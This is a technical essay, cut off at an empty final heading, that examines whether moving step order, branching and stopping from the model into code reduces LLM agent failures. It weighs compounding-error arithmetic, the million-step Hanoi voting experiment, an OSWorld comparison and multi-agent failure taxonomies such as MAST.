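# Can deterministic orchestration remove some LLM agent failures without a better model?

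## How an LLM agent decides what to do next

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) placed in a program that lets it act through tools over several steps. The model only turns text into more text. The program runs commands, opens files, fetches web pages and feeds the results back to the model. Companies have built agents this way to repair software and handle customer requests. An agent can fail because its model misreads a document or writes bad code. It can also fail by skipping a step, repeating one, taking the wrong branch or stopping too soon. In deterministic orchestration, ordinary program code controls the order of steps, the branching and when to stop. Some engineers and researchers expect this to remove some failures without a better model.

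### The loop

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer, is a typical case. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the program first builds a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to, for example, run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the program executes it, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call, which ends the turn.

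Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text one call to the model can involve, so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. This is called compaction.

The loop's code contains no description of the task. Codex gives the model a tool for writing down a plan, but the loop runs the same way whatever the plan contains. The model's replies set the order of the work, and the work ends as soon as one of them is a plain message.

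*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) breaks a similar loop into six phases: set-up, building the context, the model call, "decide", collecting the tool result, and a check on length. In the "decide" phase, code only checks whether the model's output is a tool request or a final answer and passes it on accordingly. Code makes its own choice only in the last phase, where it measures the accumulated text and either compacts it or continues the loop. Developers often also code in a maximum number of iterations, as the AI company Anthropic notes in *Building effective agents*. So even a loop that the model leads usually has a few control decisions in code. A control decision is any single choice about order, branch, repetition, retry or stopping.

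### The harness and its orchestration

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code and configuration apart from the model. Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) has a stricter definition with four requirements: a loop in which the next step depends on the last observation, tools that can change something outside the model, active selection of what enters the prompt, and at least one control that works regardless of what the model outputs. A cap on the number of tool calls would meet the last requirement.

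Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide the harness into six functions. It turns raw feedback into something the model can use, selects the contents of the prompt, coordinates retries, delegation and stopping, translates model output into real operations, stores memory, and enforces permissions and budgets. In their notation, the harness builds a context $c_t$ at step $t$ from the goal, the observations so far and the stored memory, and the model then produces an output

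$$y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

The tilde means that $y_t$ is sampled from a probability distribution, so the same context may give a different output next time. The output is a proposal that has no effect outside the model until the harness executes it.

Orchestration is the part of the harness that decides which step runs next, when to retry and when to stop. Prompts, tools and memory are other parts, though the boundaries are not always clear. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, for instance, lists handoffs between agents under orchestration but verification loops under a separate heading. A check that sends the agent back to work after a failed test also decides what runs next, so its function is orchestration. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the harness by the decisions it makes, which is more useful here. Orchestration then covers when to validate, how to recover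 from a failure and when a run may end, while choosing what text the model receives or which tools it has falls under prompts and tools.

Most comparisons of agents change the prompts, context management and loop all at once. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 52,000 runs from four general-purpose harnesses with several models, but each harness kept its own version of all three. They say that they are comparing complete systems. If one harness beats another, we can't tell how much of the difference, if any, comes from how it controls the steps.

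Changing orchestration alone can be difficult, even in a study designed to test it. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, compared two versions of a customer-service agent on the same model and scenarios. In one, an external program walked the agent through a flowchart. In the other, the model received the flowchart and managed the conversation itself. They describe the location of control as the only difference, but the prompts also differed. The external program gave the model one step's instructions at a time, whereas the self-managing version had the entire procedure in its prompt at every call.

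### Eight web pages, three arrangements

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a task small enough to follow by hand: fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and produce a report.

Under model-led orchestration, the model chooses every step. The prompt contains the eight addresses and the request. The model requests page 1, the harness fetches it and appends the text to the prompt, and the process repeats for the remaining pages. If the model requests one page at a time and makes no mistakes, the job takes nine model calls. The last call returns the report, and by then the prompt holds the text of all eight pages. Nothing outside the model enforces this sequence. Qi and colleagues describe a hypothetical run that fetches page 1 twice, leaves out page 5 or ends early, but they don't report how often a current model would make such mistakes on a list of eight.

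A developer can instead draw the job as a graph, with nodes for fetching, summarising and writing the report, and arrows between them. After each summary, the run can go on to the next page, fetch the same page again because the text looks broken, or move to the report. Code moves the run along the arrows, but the model chooses which arrow to take at this point. The graph rules out some mistakes, such as writing the report before the first fetch, because no arrow allows it. The model can still choose to write the report too early, for example after page six.

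Many published designs have this mixed form. The documentation of LangChain, the company behind the popular agent library LangGraph, includes a sample program in which a model reads a request and picks one of three branches. Dennis and colleagues used LangGraph to build their flowchart version the same way, with an extra model call at every fork. Their travel-booking procedure had 3 forks among 14 nodes, and their insurance procedure had 6 among 55, so code determined most of the transitions and the model chose the next step only at the forks.

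Such systems are only partly deterministic, though vendors tend to call them deterministic. Google's *Why we built ADK 2.0*, which presents a new version of the company's toolkit for building agents, turns a refund process into a "deterministic directed graph". Code fetches the customer's purchase history. A model then compares the complaint with the refund policy, under instructions to output exactly "true" or "false". A short function sends the run to the refund step if the letters "true" occur anywhere in the output and otherwise to the step that closes the ticket, so a reply of "not true" would trigger the refund.

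The same thing happens in Microsoft's *Conductor*, which announces an open-source tool for running several agents together and advertises deterministic routing that uses no model tokens. In the sample workflow, one model writes a design document, and a second reviews it and fills in a field named "approved". If the field is true, the workflow ends. Otherwise, the document goes back to the first model. The routing step is repeatable and uses no model tokens, but the value it reads is the second model's judgment, so the same document might pass on one run and fail on the next.

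Researchers also don't always distinguish clearly between code choosing the next step and a model choosing it. Qi and colleagues write that in their design the model "cannot alter the program's execution path", yet they also let the program prompt the model with "which stage next?" and branch on the reply. Anthropic separates workflows, which follow predefined code paths, from agents, which direct themselves, and counts routing as a workflow even when a model does the classifying. This is a sensible way to sort designs by how much freedom the model has, but it groups systems in which a model picks the branch with systems in which no model influences the path.

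In the remaining arrangement code makes every control decision, and the model only summarises:

```
summaries = []
for address in addresses:
    page = fetch(address)
    summaries.append(summarise(page))    # the only model call
report = "\n\n".join(summaries)
```

Each model call receives one page and returns one summary. A summary cannot make the loop skip page 5 or stop after page 6. A production version would also retry up to three times if the server returned an error, and note the gap in the report if the page was still missing. The code can check these conditions itself, using information such as an error code or a count.

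The data a workflow branches on is a better guide than the tool's name to whether a model chooses the next step. Conductor can run a program's test suite as a step and branch on whether the tests passed, without involving a model in that choice. Google's older building blocks, described in *Template agent workflows*, run their steps in sequence, in parallel or in a loop without using a model to decide the order. *Building an internal agent* describes one company's in-house system, which has a setting that hands control to either the model or a script, both with access to the same tools.

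Let $s_t$ be the state that the code can observe at step $t$, $y_t$ the model's output, and $f$ a fixed rule. If the model directs the workflow, the next step is whatever $y_t$ specifies, within the harness's limits. If the model only chooses between branches of a graph, the next step is $f(s_t, y_t)$, and the graph's edges limit the possible results. If code controls everything, the next step is $f(s_t)$.

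Some would object that the eight-page program above is no longer an agent. Macedo excludes fixed pipelines from the definition of an agent harness because their next step does not depend on the result of the previous one, and Anthropic would call the program a workflow. Although the objection is about terminology, it matters in practice because, for some tasks, moving every control decision into code means choosing not to use an agent in the narrow sense.

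### What "deterministic" promises

Orchestration is strictly deterministic when fixed code makes the control decisions, so that the same observed state always leads to the same next step. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) defines it similarly for a system that translates programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. For fixed inputs, configuration and system state, the same tools must run in the same order under the same conditions, and only the code the model generates may vary.

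In that definition, a change in "system state" can change the program's path even when its rules stay the same. If page 5 loads on Monday but times out on Tuesday, the eight-page program takes a different path on Tuesday. The state can also include things the model has produced. One of the conditions in Lwin and Kumar's system is whether any files changed, and the model writes those changes. Lwin and Kumar also say that identical inputs give identical sequences of tool calls, which can hold only if the model's text never changes whether one of those conditions is met.

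Makers of workflow engines use "deterministic" in a weaker sense. Temporal (2025), whose software lets long-running programs survive a crash, keeps a record of every completed operation. After a crash, the engine runs the code again from the start and checks it against the record, so the code has to request the same operations in the same order. Mistral, a French AI company, sets the same rule for its workflows and warns in its documentation that code which reads the clock or draws a random number can break the match. The model's choices are part of the record and can be anything. In Temporal's sample program, the model picks every tool. In this sense, even the model-led version of the eight-page task would count as deterministic, because it would follow the same path given the same recorded replies.

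Deterministic orchestration, in any sense of the term, does not guarantee that a model will produce the same text each time. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each next word or word fragment. At zero the model always takes the most probable one, but its output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A change in batch size can change how the server groups additions, which slightly changes the sums. In the lab's demonstration, summarised in *The Unseen Variable*, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. After the lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 were identical. On an ordinary shared server, then, a model's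 choice of branch is not deterministic even at temperature zero.

A repeatable path can still give wrong results. Google's *Sequential agents* points out that a fixed sequence governs only the order of the steps, and that the steps themselves may or may not use a model. The eight-page program will summarise page 5 on every run in which the page loads, but the summary may be wrong every time. If the developer left page 5 off the list, the program will omit it on every run.

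The reason to move control into code is that loops and branches run reliably in ordinary programs. Measuring how many failures this removes requires changing the orchestration while keeping the model and the tasks the same. Lwin and Kumar's design comes close to this. They kept the models, prompts, tools, settings and source programs the same and varied only what controlled the execution. Suppose that an agent fails on 100 tasks with the model in control, and that 20 of those tasks succeed once code takes over. The removable share, the fraction of failed tasks that succeed when only the orchestration changes, is then 20%. The net reduction in failures also depends on how many tasks succeeded before the change and fail after it.

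## The argument for letting code decide the order of steps

The case for moving control decisions into code rests on four premises:

1. Some agent failures come from wrong control decisions.
2. With the right decision in place of the wrong one, the task would have succeeded.
3. A programmer can write the right decision down as a rule before the run starts.
4. Code that makes the decision causes fewer new failures than it removes.

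If all four conditions hold for some set of tasks, deterministic orchestration removes failures in those tasks without a change of model. The eight-page job illustrates the conditions. A model-led run writes its report after page 6. If it had continued through pages 7 and 8, the report would have been complete, provided that the summaries were right. The rule "fetch every address on the list" was available from the start. Code could still cause new failures, for example by abandoning the whole job when page 5 times out, where a model might have looked for another copy.

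The most important premise is that someone can write the rule in advance, because it determines which tasks the argument covers. The other premises affect how many failures disappear. Writing the rule is trivial for a list of web pages but may be impossible for an unexplained software bug, because the next file to open depends on what the last one contained. Without a rule, code has nothing to execute, and with a wrong rule it makes the same mistake on every run. Qi and colleagues accept this limit. They leave brainstorming and open-ended research to the model, and argue only that a workflow with a known structure belongs in a program.

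### Why a small error rate adds up

The strongest statement of the argument also comes from Qi and colleagues. A model samples its output, so a model that chooses the next step is "sampling a control-flow edge from a probability distribution". Each choice could be wrong, and a long run contains many of them. A loop written in ordinary code to run eight times will do so, however long the task or badly worded the prompt. Qi and colleagues conclude that skipped steps and early stops follow from the architecture, and that neither a better prompt nor a stronger model can guarantee that they won't happen.

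Suppose that a run needs $n$ control decisions and that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of a run with no wrong decision is then

$$P(\text{clean run}) = p^n.$$

| Accuracy per decision | Clean runs with 100 decisions | Decisions at which half the runs are still clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,931 |

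So a model that chooses correctly 99 times in 100 would make at least one wrong decision in almost two-thirds of its 100-decision runs. These accuracies are assumptions, as Qi and colleagues don't measure $p$ for any model.

The same arithmetic applies to everything else the model samples. Suppose the run also contains 100 pieces of content, such as summaries or edits, each right with probability 0.99. Only 13% of runs then have no error of either sort. If code makes every control decision correctly, the figure rises to 37%, and the remaining runs still contain content errors. The removable share of failures in this example is about 27%, even though 63% of the original runs contained a wrong control decision.

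### Dependent errors and recovery

The formula makes three doubtful assumptions: that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant through a run, and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

Yann LeCun applied the same formula in 2023 to the tokens (words or word fragments) that a model writes one after another. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the estimate is accurate only when errors are independent, and a model's errors are not, because it reads back its own output. In 100 runs of 100 decisions each, an average accuracy of 0.99 gives about 100 errors in total. If the errors were independent, they would be spread over about 63 runs. If an agent that goes wrong tends to keep going wrong, and each affected run contains ten errors, they would fall in only about ten runs.

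Accuracy can also fall as a run gets longer, which makes the formula too optimistic. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on puzzles that require an exact record of a changing state. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they fitted an error rate of

$$\epsilon(d) = 0.02 + 0.001\,d$$

at step $d$, so the chance of a mistake doubles by step 20. A constant 2% would leave about 55% of 30-step solutions correct. The growing rate leaves 35%, and GPT-4o scored 34%. Since they fitted the curve to the same scores, the match confirms only its general shape.

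But agents can recover from errors. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, an accuracy of 0.99 has the same effect as 0.999. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Agents can therefore often complete a task despite making errors, but judging by these figures, one unrepaired error does about as much damage as several. The comparison is observational, and agents may be more likely both to recover and to finish when the task is easier.

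In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an LLM annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 34 of the runs, the system responded to the problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but it never fully removed the faulty information. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent fell into the same loop in a different form. A sample of failures leaves out the runs in which recovery worked, but these cases still count against the premise that the right decision would have saved the task. Code that breaks a loop won't help much if the agent resumes with the same false belief.

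Comparisons of agents rarely isolate the effect of compounding errors. *Less Is More* (2026) compares several designs for a chatbot that answers questions about source code. On Qwen 72B, the largest model with clean data, an agent that chose its own tool calls got 25.0% of the results right, while another design got 58.3%. Across three models, the agent solved nothing that the other design missed. The paper suggests compounding errors as the explanation but adds that the experiment did not isolate them. Only one of the three failure patterns it describes is clearly a problem of control, in which the agent loops through exploratory tool calls until it runs out of steps. In the other two, the model reasons wrongly over a large set of results or garbles a correct result when it writes the answer.

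### If the model is good enough

The formula also supplies an objection to the argument. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it, with the same assumptions, to calculate the longest task that a model completes with a given success rate. If the required rate is $s$, the length is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

When $p$ is close to 1, a tiny improvement makes $H$ much larger, and each extra nine in the table above multiplies it by about ten. For a task of fixed length, wrong control decisions therefore become negligible with a strong enough model. At an accuracy of 0.9999, they would cause one run in a hundred to fail on a task with 100 decisions, and most remaining failures would probably have other causes.

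Qi and colleagues answer that a lower error rate is still not a guarantee, and they say the same of several popular remedies. An agent that reflects on its mistakes still samples the decision whether to retry. Forcing the model's output into a valid format ensures that the "next step" field is well formed, but the step in it may be wrong. If the model writes a plan first and code then executes it, the code will execute the plan even if it is bad.

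This is correct about guarantees, and for a payment or a deletion one failure in a hundred may be too many. But how many failures disappear depends on the error rate, which they don't report. Their guarantee also covers only the execution of the steps, not the success of the task. How far newer models have already closed the gap has to be measured and can't be derived from the formula.

### A million steps without an error

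Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a task in which even a very low error rate makes failure almost certain. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. At an accuracy of 0.999 per move, the chance of an error-free solution would be about 1 in $10^{456}$.

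The program made a separate set of model calls for each move. Every prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The program repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because both problems tended to accompany confused reasoning. With gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, the system made every move correctly.

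Most of the arithmetic is in the voting. If a reply is right with probability $p$, and all wrong replies agree on the same wrong answer (the worst case), a vote with a winning margin of $k$ picks the right answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At $p = 0.999$, a margin of two gives about a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A margin of three gives 99.9%.

The fixed loop kept the run from skipping a move or stopping halfway. But with only one reply per move, the run would almost certainly have failed, because the model would sooner or later have moved the wrong disk or written down the wrong position. Voting removed these step errors. Code control made the voting practical, since the program has to settle each move before it starts the next. However, Meyerson and colleagues did not test a model managing the same loop with the same votes, so the experiment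 does not show how much the fixed order contributed.

The experiment also assumes that the rule can be written in advance. Every prompt included the strategy, and Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing whether models can execute a plan, not whether they can find one. They note that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle without a model.

Voting requires that repeated replies not share the same mistake. In a trial of two independent runs on 10,000 positions, no position produced an error in both. In the full run, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The program must also recognize when two answers agree. That is easy when the answer is a disk and a peg, but two good summaries of a web page will rarely match word for word.

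### Shorter prompts

Each call in the Hanoi experiment had a short prompt because the program passed on only the current position and the last move. Qi and colleagues' second argument for using code is that it shortens prompts. When a model leads, its prompt has to include the run's history so that it can work out where it is in the task. Over the nine calls of the eight-page job, the model processes the equivalent of 36 pages, since the first prompt contains no pages, the second contains one and the last contains eight. When code runs the loop, the model processes eight. For 100 pages, the figures are 5,050 and 100. Long prompts cost more, and Qi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models reasoned less accurately as the input grew.

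One proposal is to build each prompt from the program's call tree, which records which function called which. Suppose function A calls function B, and B makes two model calls, C and then D. While C runs, its prompt includes the context of A and B. When C finishes, B keeps a one-line summary of the result. D's prompt then includes the context of A and B and that summary, but none of C's intermediate work. The length of a prompt therefore depends on how deeply the calls are nested, not on how many steps the run has taken.

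This bound still lets the prompt grow with the number of steps, though much more slowly. If B makes 100 model calls in a loop, it accumulates 100 one-line summaries. A summary can also leave out a detail that a later call needs, which is the same objection Qi and colleagues raise to compaction. Their system keeps the full record for debugging, but no model call receives all of it.

Shortening prompts is a separate change from letting code control the steps. A model-led agent can trim its history, as Codex does, and a program that controls every step can still paste the whole history into each prompt. If a system makes both changes and improves, the gain may come from either. The customer-service comparison by Dennis and colleagues has this problem.

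### Exact calculation by a tool

A model leading a long task has to do some bookkeeping, such as tracking which pages it has fetched and which tests have passed. Guo and colleagues tested bookkeeping on its own. In their main test, a model had to rearrange up to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, twelve models working unaided each solved between 17% and 42%. With access to a program that finds the exact solution, they solved between 76% and 94%.

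Other kinds of help did much less. Telling the model the number of swaps in the best solution raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points, and encouraging it to reason for longer raised it by about one. The depth at which unaided accuracy falls to 50%, which Guo and colleagues call the "deterministic horizon", was between 19 and 31 steps for these models. The newest of the models dates from November 2025, so the range may not hold for current ones.

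The experiment delegated a calculation but left the model in control. The prompt told the model to use the solver and how to call it, but the model still had to make the call, read the answer and copy it out. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures, between 6% and 24%, to mistakes in this exchange. Because their solver is always right, they treat the improvement as an upper limit on how much delegation can help. The unaided models also worked within a single long answer, whereas an agent that records its progress in a file or sees the result of each action has less to remember.

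The results support the narrower point that code should handle exact record-keeping over many steps. It can do so whether code or the model controls the order of steps. Wensel (2026), in *Determinism Injection*, cites Guo and colleagues in support of a design he calls the inverse of code orchestrating small prompts. In this design, a large prompt orchestrates the work, and the model calls ordinary programs to look things up and change state. One of these programs works out the next state of a workflow, so the rule is in code, but the model still has to call the program and follow the result. Wensel reports lower cost and better reasoning but gives no figures.

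### The OSWorld result

Qi and colleagues offer one benchmark result as evidence for the whole design. *OSWorld* is a set of tasks on a real computer desktop, such as changing a browser setting or moving data between applications, and a script checks the outcome of each. People complete about 72% of the tasks. Qi and colleagues report 86.8% for their agent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in at most 15 steps, compared with 72.1% for Sonnet 4.6 without their harness in at most 100 steps.

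They took that baseline from the benchmark's public leaderboard rather than running it themselves. Their 86.8% covers three domains (the Chrome browser, the operating system, and tasks that involve several applications), while Sonnet 4.6's 72.1% covers the whole benchmark. Comparing the same three domains would widen their lead slightly, because Sonnet 4.6's leaderboard scores there average roughly 70% when weighted by the number of tasks.

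The larger problem is that the agent differs from the leaderboard entry for Sonnet 4.6 in many other ways. According to its public description, *GUI Agent Harness* (Fzkuji, 2026), the agent has a detector for buttons and icons, text recognition, a memory of screens it has seen, and a separate model call to check whether the last action worked. It can also hand part of a task to the model with full access to the command line and files, whereas the leaderboard entry had no such channel for running code. The two systems also count steps differently. One step of the agent includes a check, a plan and an action, and the action may be command-line work, so comparing 15 steps with 100 gives only weak evidence about efficiency.

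Here too, only part of the control over the task moved into code. In every step, the program takes a screenshot, has the model check the previous action, asks it for a plan and carries the plan out, in that order. The program also ends the run after the maximum number of steps. But the model picks each action, and "done" is one of the actions it can pick. The loop doesn't prevent the model from skipping part of the user's task or stopping too soon, the failures that the argument began with.

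Other entries suggest tools could explain a good part of the gap. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of August, another company's harness, which can run code and also uses Sonnet 4.6, scores 81.5% on the full benchmark. The leaderboard does not record whether code or the model controls that harness's steps. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, scores 86.0% with no such additions. To isolate the effect of control, Qi and colleagues would have to give Sonnet 4.6 the same detector, memory, checks and command-line access on the same tasks, and change only whether the program or the model decides the next step.

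## Which failures count as control-flow failures, and how common they are

A control-flow failure is a failed task in which a wrong control decision was the decisive error. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) defines the decisive error as the one that determines the eventual failure. The paper identifies it afterwards from the whole run, and it need not be the first mistake. Counting control-flow failures therefore takes more than spotting loops and skipped steps in a log, because a run can contain a wrong control decision and still fail for another reason. One can test a case by asking whether the task would have succeeded if the control decision had been right. For instance, stopping the eight-page job after page 6 is decisive only if the summaries are right.

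Several other kinds of failure can look like control-flow failures. A step error is a mistake in the content of a step, such as a wrong summary or a faulty patch. An unclear task specification leaves the agent to guess what the user wanted, so it may do the wrong task even if it runs the steps in the correct order.

In a malformed tool call, the model may have chosen a sensible action but written it in a form the program can't read. This can be common with small models. *MASLab* (2025), a shared code library for multi-agent systems, analyzes errors in AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first recruit a team of agents in a prescribed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors made up 53% of failures on a general-knowledge test, 57% on a mathematics test and about 22% on a set of science questions, although the percentages published for the science set add up to 102%.

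Infrastructure faults are the easiest to confuse with bad control. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, give the example of a tool call that keeps failing, which looks the same to a user whether the agent or the outside service is at fault. If the agent retries without using the error message, it is managing its retries badly. If the request was valid and the service had changed or gone down, the fault is in the service.

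### Two hard cases

Suppose an agent runs the tests, misreads a failure as a pass and stops. Stopping was the wrong control decision, but the agent would have kept working if it had read the output correctly. The decisive error is the misreading, so this is a step error.

Code could still have prevented the failure. A test program returns an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. A gate, which is a check in code that must pass before the next step can run, can read that number without the model. A failure's cause and its remedy can therefore belong to different categories. If the result were prose that only the model could interpret, a gate could not check it.

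Suppose the instructions tell the agent to run the tests before it finishes, and it never does. Skipping that step is a wrong control decision, but whether it was decisive depends on the rest of the run. If the patch was correct, the omission did no harm. If the patch had a bug that the agent would have fixed after seeing a test fail, the omission was decisive, even though the bug itself is a step error. If the agent couldn't have fixed the bug, the task would have failed anyway. An annotator can see in the log that the agent didn't run the tests but has to guess what it would have done with the results.

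### Fourteen failure modes

Several later counts borrow their categories from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Berkeley study of systems in which several agents work together. Human experts read about 150 traces, which are complete logs of runs, and described what went wrong without a prepared list. They then merged their descriptions into the 14 failure modes of the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

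To check the definitions, annotators labelled the same traces separately and compared the results using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human annotators reached 0.88. An LLM annotator reached 0.77 against the human labels, and the team used it to label the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Most of the labels behind the published percentages are therefore the LLM's.

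The table lists each failure mode with its share. Cemri and colleagues don't sort the modes by whether code could prevent them, so the last column is an inference from their definitions of the modes.

| Failure mode | Share of labels | Could fixed code prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 15.7% | Yes, if the steps are known in advance |
| Failure to recognise completion | 12.4% | Yes, if code can test for completion |
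| Premature termination | 6.2% | Yes, if code can test for completion |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | Yes |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | In part: code can force a check to run |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | 13.2% | In part: when the mismatch is about the next step |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | In part: when the agent skips a required step |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Only where a test in code can replace the model's verdict |
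| Task derailment | 7.4% | In part: code can limit the available steps |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | No: noticing an ambiguity takes judgement |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Not by orchestration: this is a memory problem |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | No |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | In part: code can restrict each role's tools |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | No |

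The four modes with a "yes" account for 36.5% of the labels, mostly from step repetition and failure to recognise completion. Forced checks would add part of the 8.2% for missing or incomplete verification. Each "yes" holds only if a programmer can write the rule. For example, a cap on the number of steps will end a run when the agent doesn't recognise that it has finished, but it will also end a run that still has work to do.

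The 36.5% is a share of all labels, since the shares in the table add up to 100%, apart from rounding. One run can carry several labels, so 36.5% is not the proportion of failed tasks that code could save. Suppose 100 failed runs carry three different labels each. About 110 of the 300 labels would belong to the four modes. Step repetition alone would appear in about 47 runs, since a run can carry each label only once. The four modes together could therefore affect anywhere from about 47 runs to all 100, and the labels don't show how many of those runs failed because of a wrong control decision. The study's appendix also records failure modes in runs that succeeded.

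The models studied date from 2024 and early 2025, and their failures may not be typical of current models. Cemri and colleagues also looked for failures that better system design could fix, rather than for the limits of the models, which makes control-flow failures look more common than they would in a count of all failures.

The categories have also changed between versions of the study. A workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 failure modes in four categories, based on five systems and four annotators. An intermediate version put 41.8% of labels under system design, 36.9% under misalignment between agents and 21.3% under verification. In the current version, the figures are 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%. The collection of traces grew between those two versions, so these shifts of a few points don't show whether agents have improved.

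### What the changes to ChatDev fixed

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix some of the failures. ChatDev, one of the seven frameworks, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. The original version succeeded on 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. After a change that gave one role the final say, it succeeded on 34.4%. People sometimes cite this gain of 9.4 percentage points as evidence for better orchestration.

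The appendix, however, shows that the team made this change by editing prompts, not code, and that the same edit rewrote the instructions for the agents that check the work. The gain could come from either part. The gain is three tasks, 11 instead of 8, which is smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 11 points) if we treat the two sets of results as independent samples.

A second change did alter the orchestration. ChatDev had originally moved through its phases in one direction, but the new version could loop back for further rounds of review, up to a fixed maximum, until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied the reviews. Success rose to 40.6%, or 13 tasks. Code guaranteed that the process could return to an earlier phase, but a model still decided when the work was good enough. The result suggests that another round of review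 helps, though the gain of five tasks out of 32 could be partly luck. The experiment didn't test a stopping rule in code.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the Berkeley study, muddles these figures. It gives 15.6% as roughly the most that manual changes such as prompt engineering achieved. In the Berkeley study's appendix, 15.6 points is the gain from the new loop, and prompt edits alone gave 9.4 points. The article also cites gains of up to 53% from structural changes such as a strict state machine (a program that allows only certain steps to follow each other), but that figure comes from an earlier blog post, not from the runs it analyses.

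### Repetition in runs that succeed

Those runs come from IT operations, where an agent built with Codex had to find the cause of a computer system's outage. Sebin and colleagues labeled 310 traces using the 14 failure modes. Failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, contained 2.6 different modes on average, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest. Because each failed run from the two weaker models gets about twice as many labels, those models would dominate the percentages in a pooled count.

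Step repetition, the most common mode in the Berkeley study, was nearly useless as a sign of failure because it occurred in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. An engineer or agent checking whether a service is recovering has to query the same metric several times. Gemini's failed runs contained less repetition than its successful ones, which Sebin and colleagues take as a sign that it sometimes stopped checking too early. A rule against repeated calls would stop some pointless loops, but on this kind of work it would also block useful steps.

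Incorrect verification separated failed from successful runs much better. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the percentages for the same three models:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The agent accepts a wrong diagnosis and ends the investigation. As with the misread test, the agent stops wrongly because an earlier judgement was wrong. Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before the agent may finish. This would work where a cleared alert reliably shows that the problem is over.

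Control problems were more prominent for Kimi K2. Premature termination was 46 percentage points more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones, and failure to recognise that the task was complete was 43 points more common. In 92% of its failures, compared with 31% of Gemini's, it named the right next step and then ran a redundant or irrelevant command. Code that carried out the named step would remove some of these cases. Sebin and colleagues suggest a state machine for Kimi K2 but did not test one in this study.

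Their sorting of failures into fatal and harmless ones deserves some caution, because they list incorrect verification and the mismatch between reasoning and action as fatal in one passage and as recoverable in another. A mode's frequency in failed runs doesn't show whether it is fatal, since hard tasks may produce both the mode and the failure.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also reports how often each failure mode occurred, supposedly in its own trajectories. But its percentages match the Berkeley study's to the decimal, so they are probably not a separate measurement.

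### One decisive error per run

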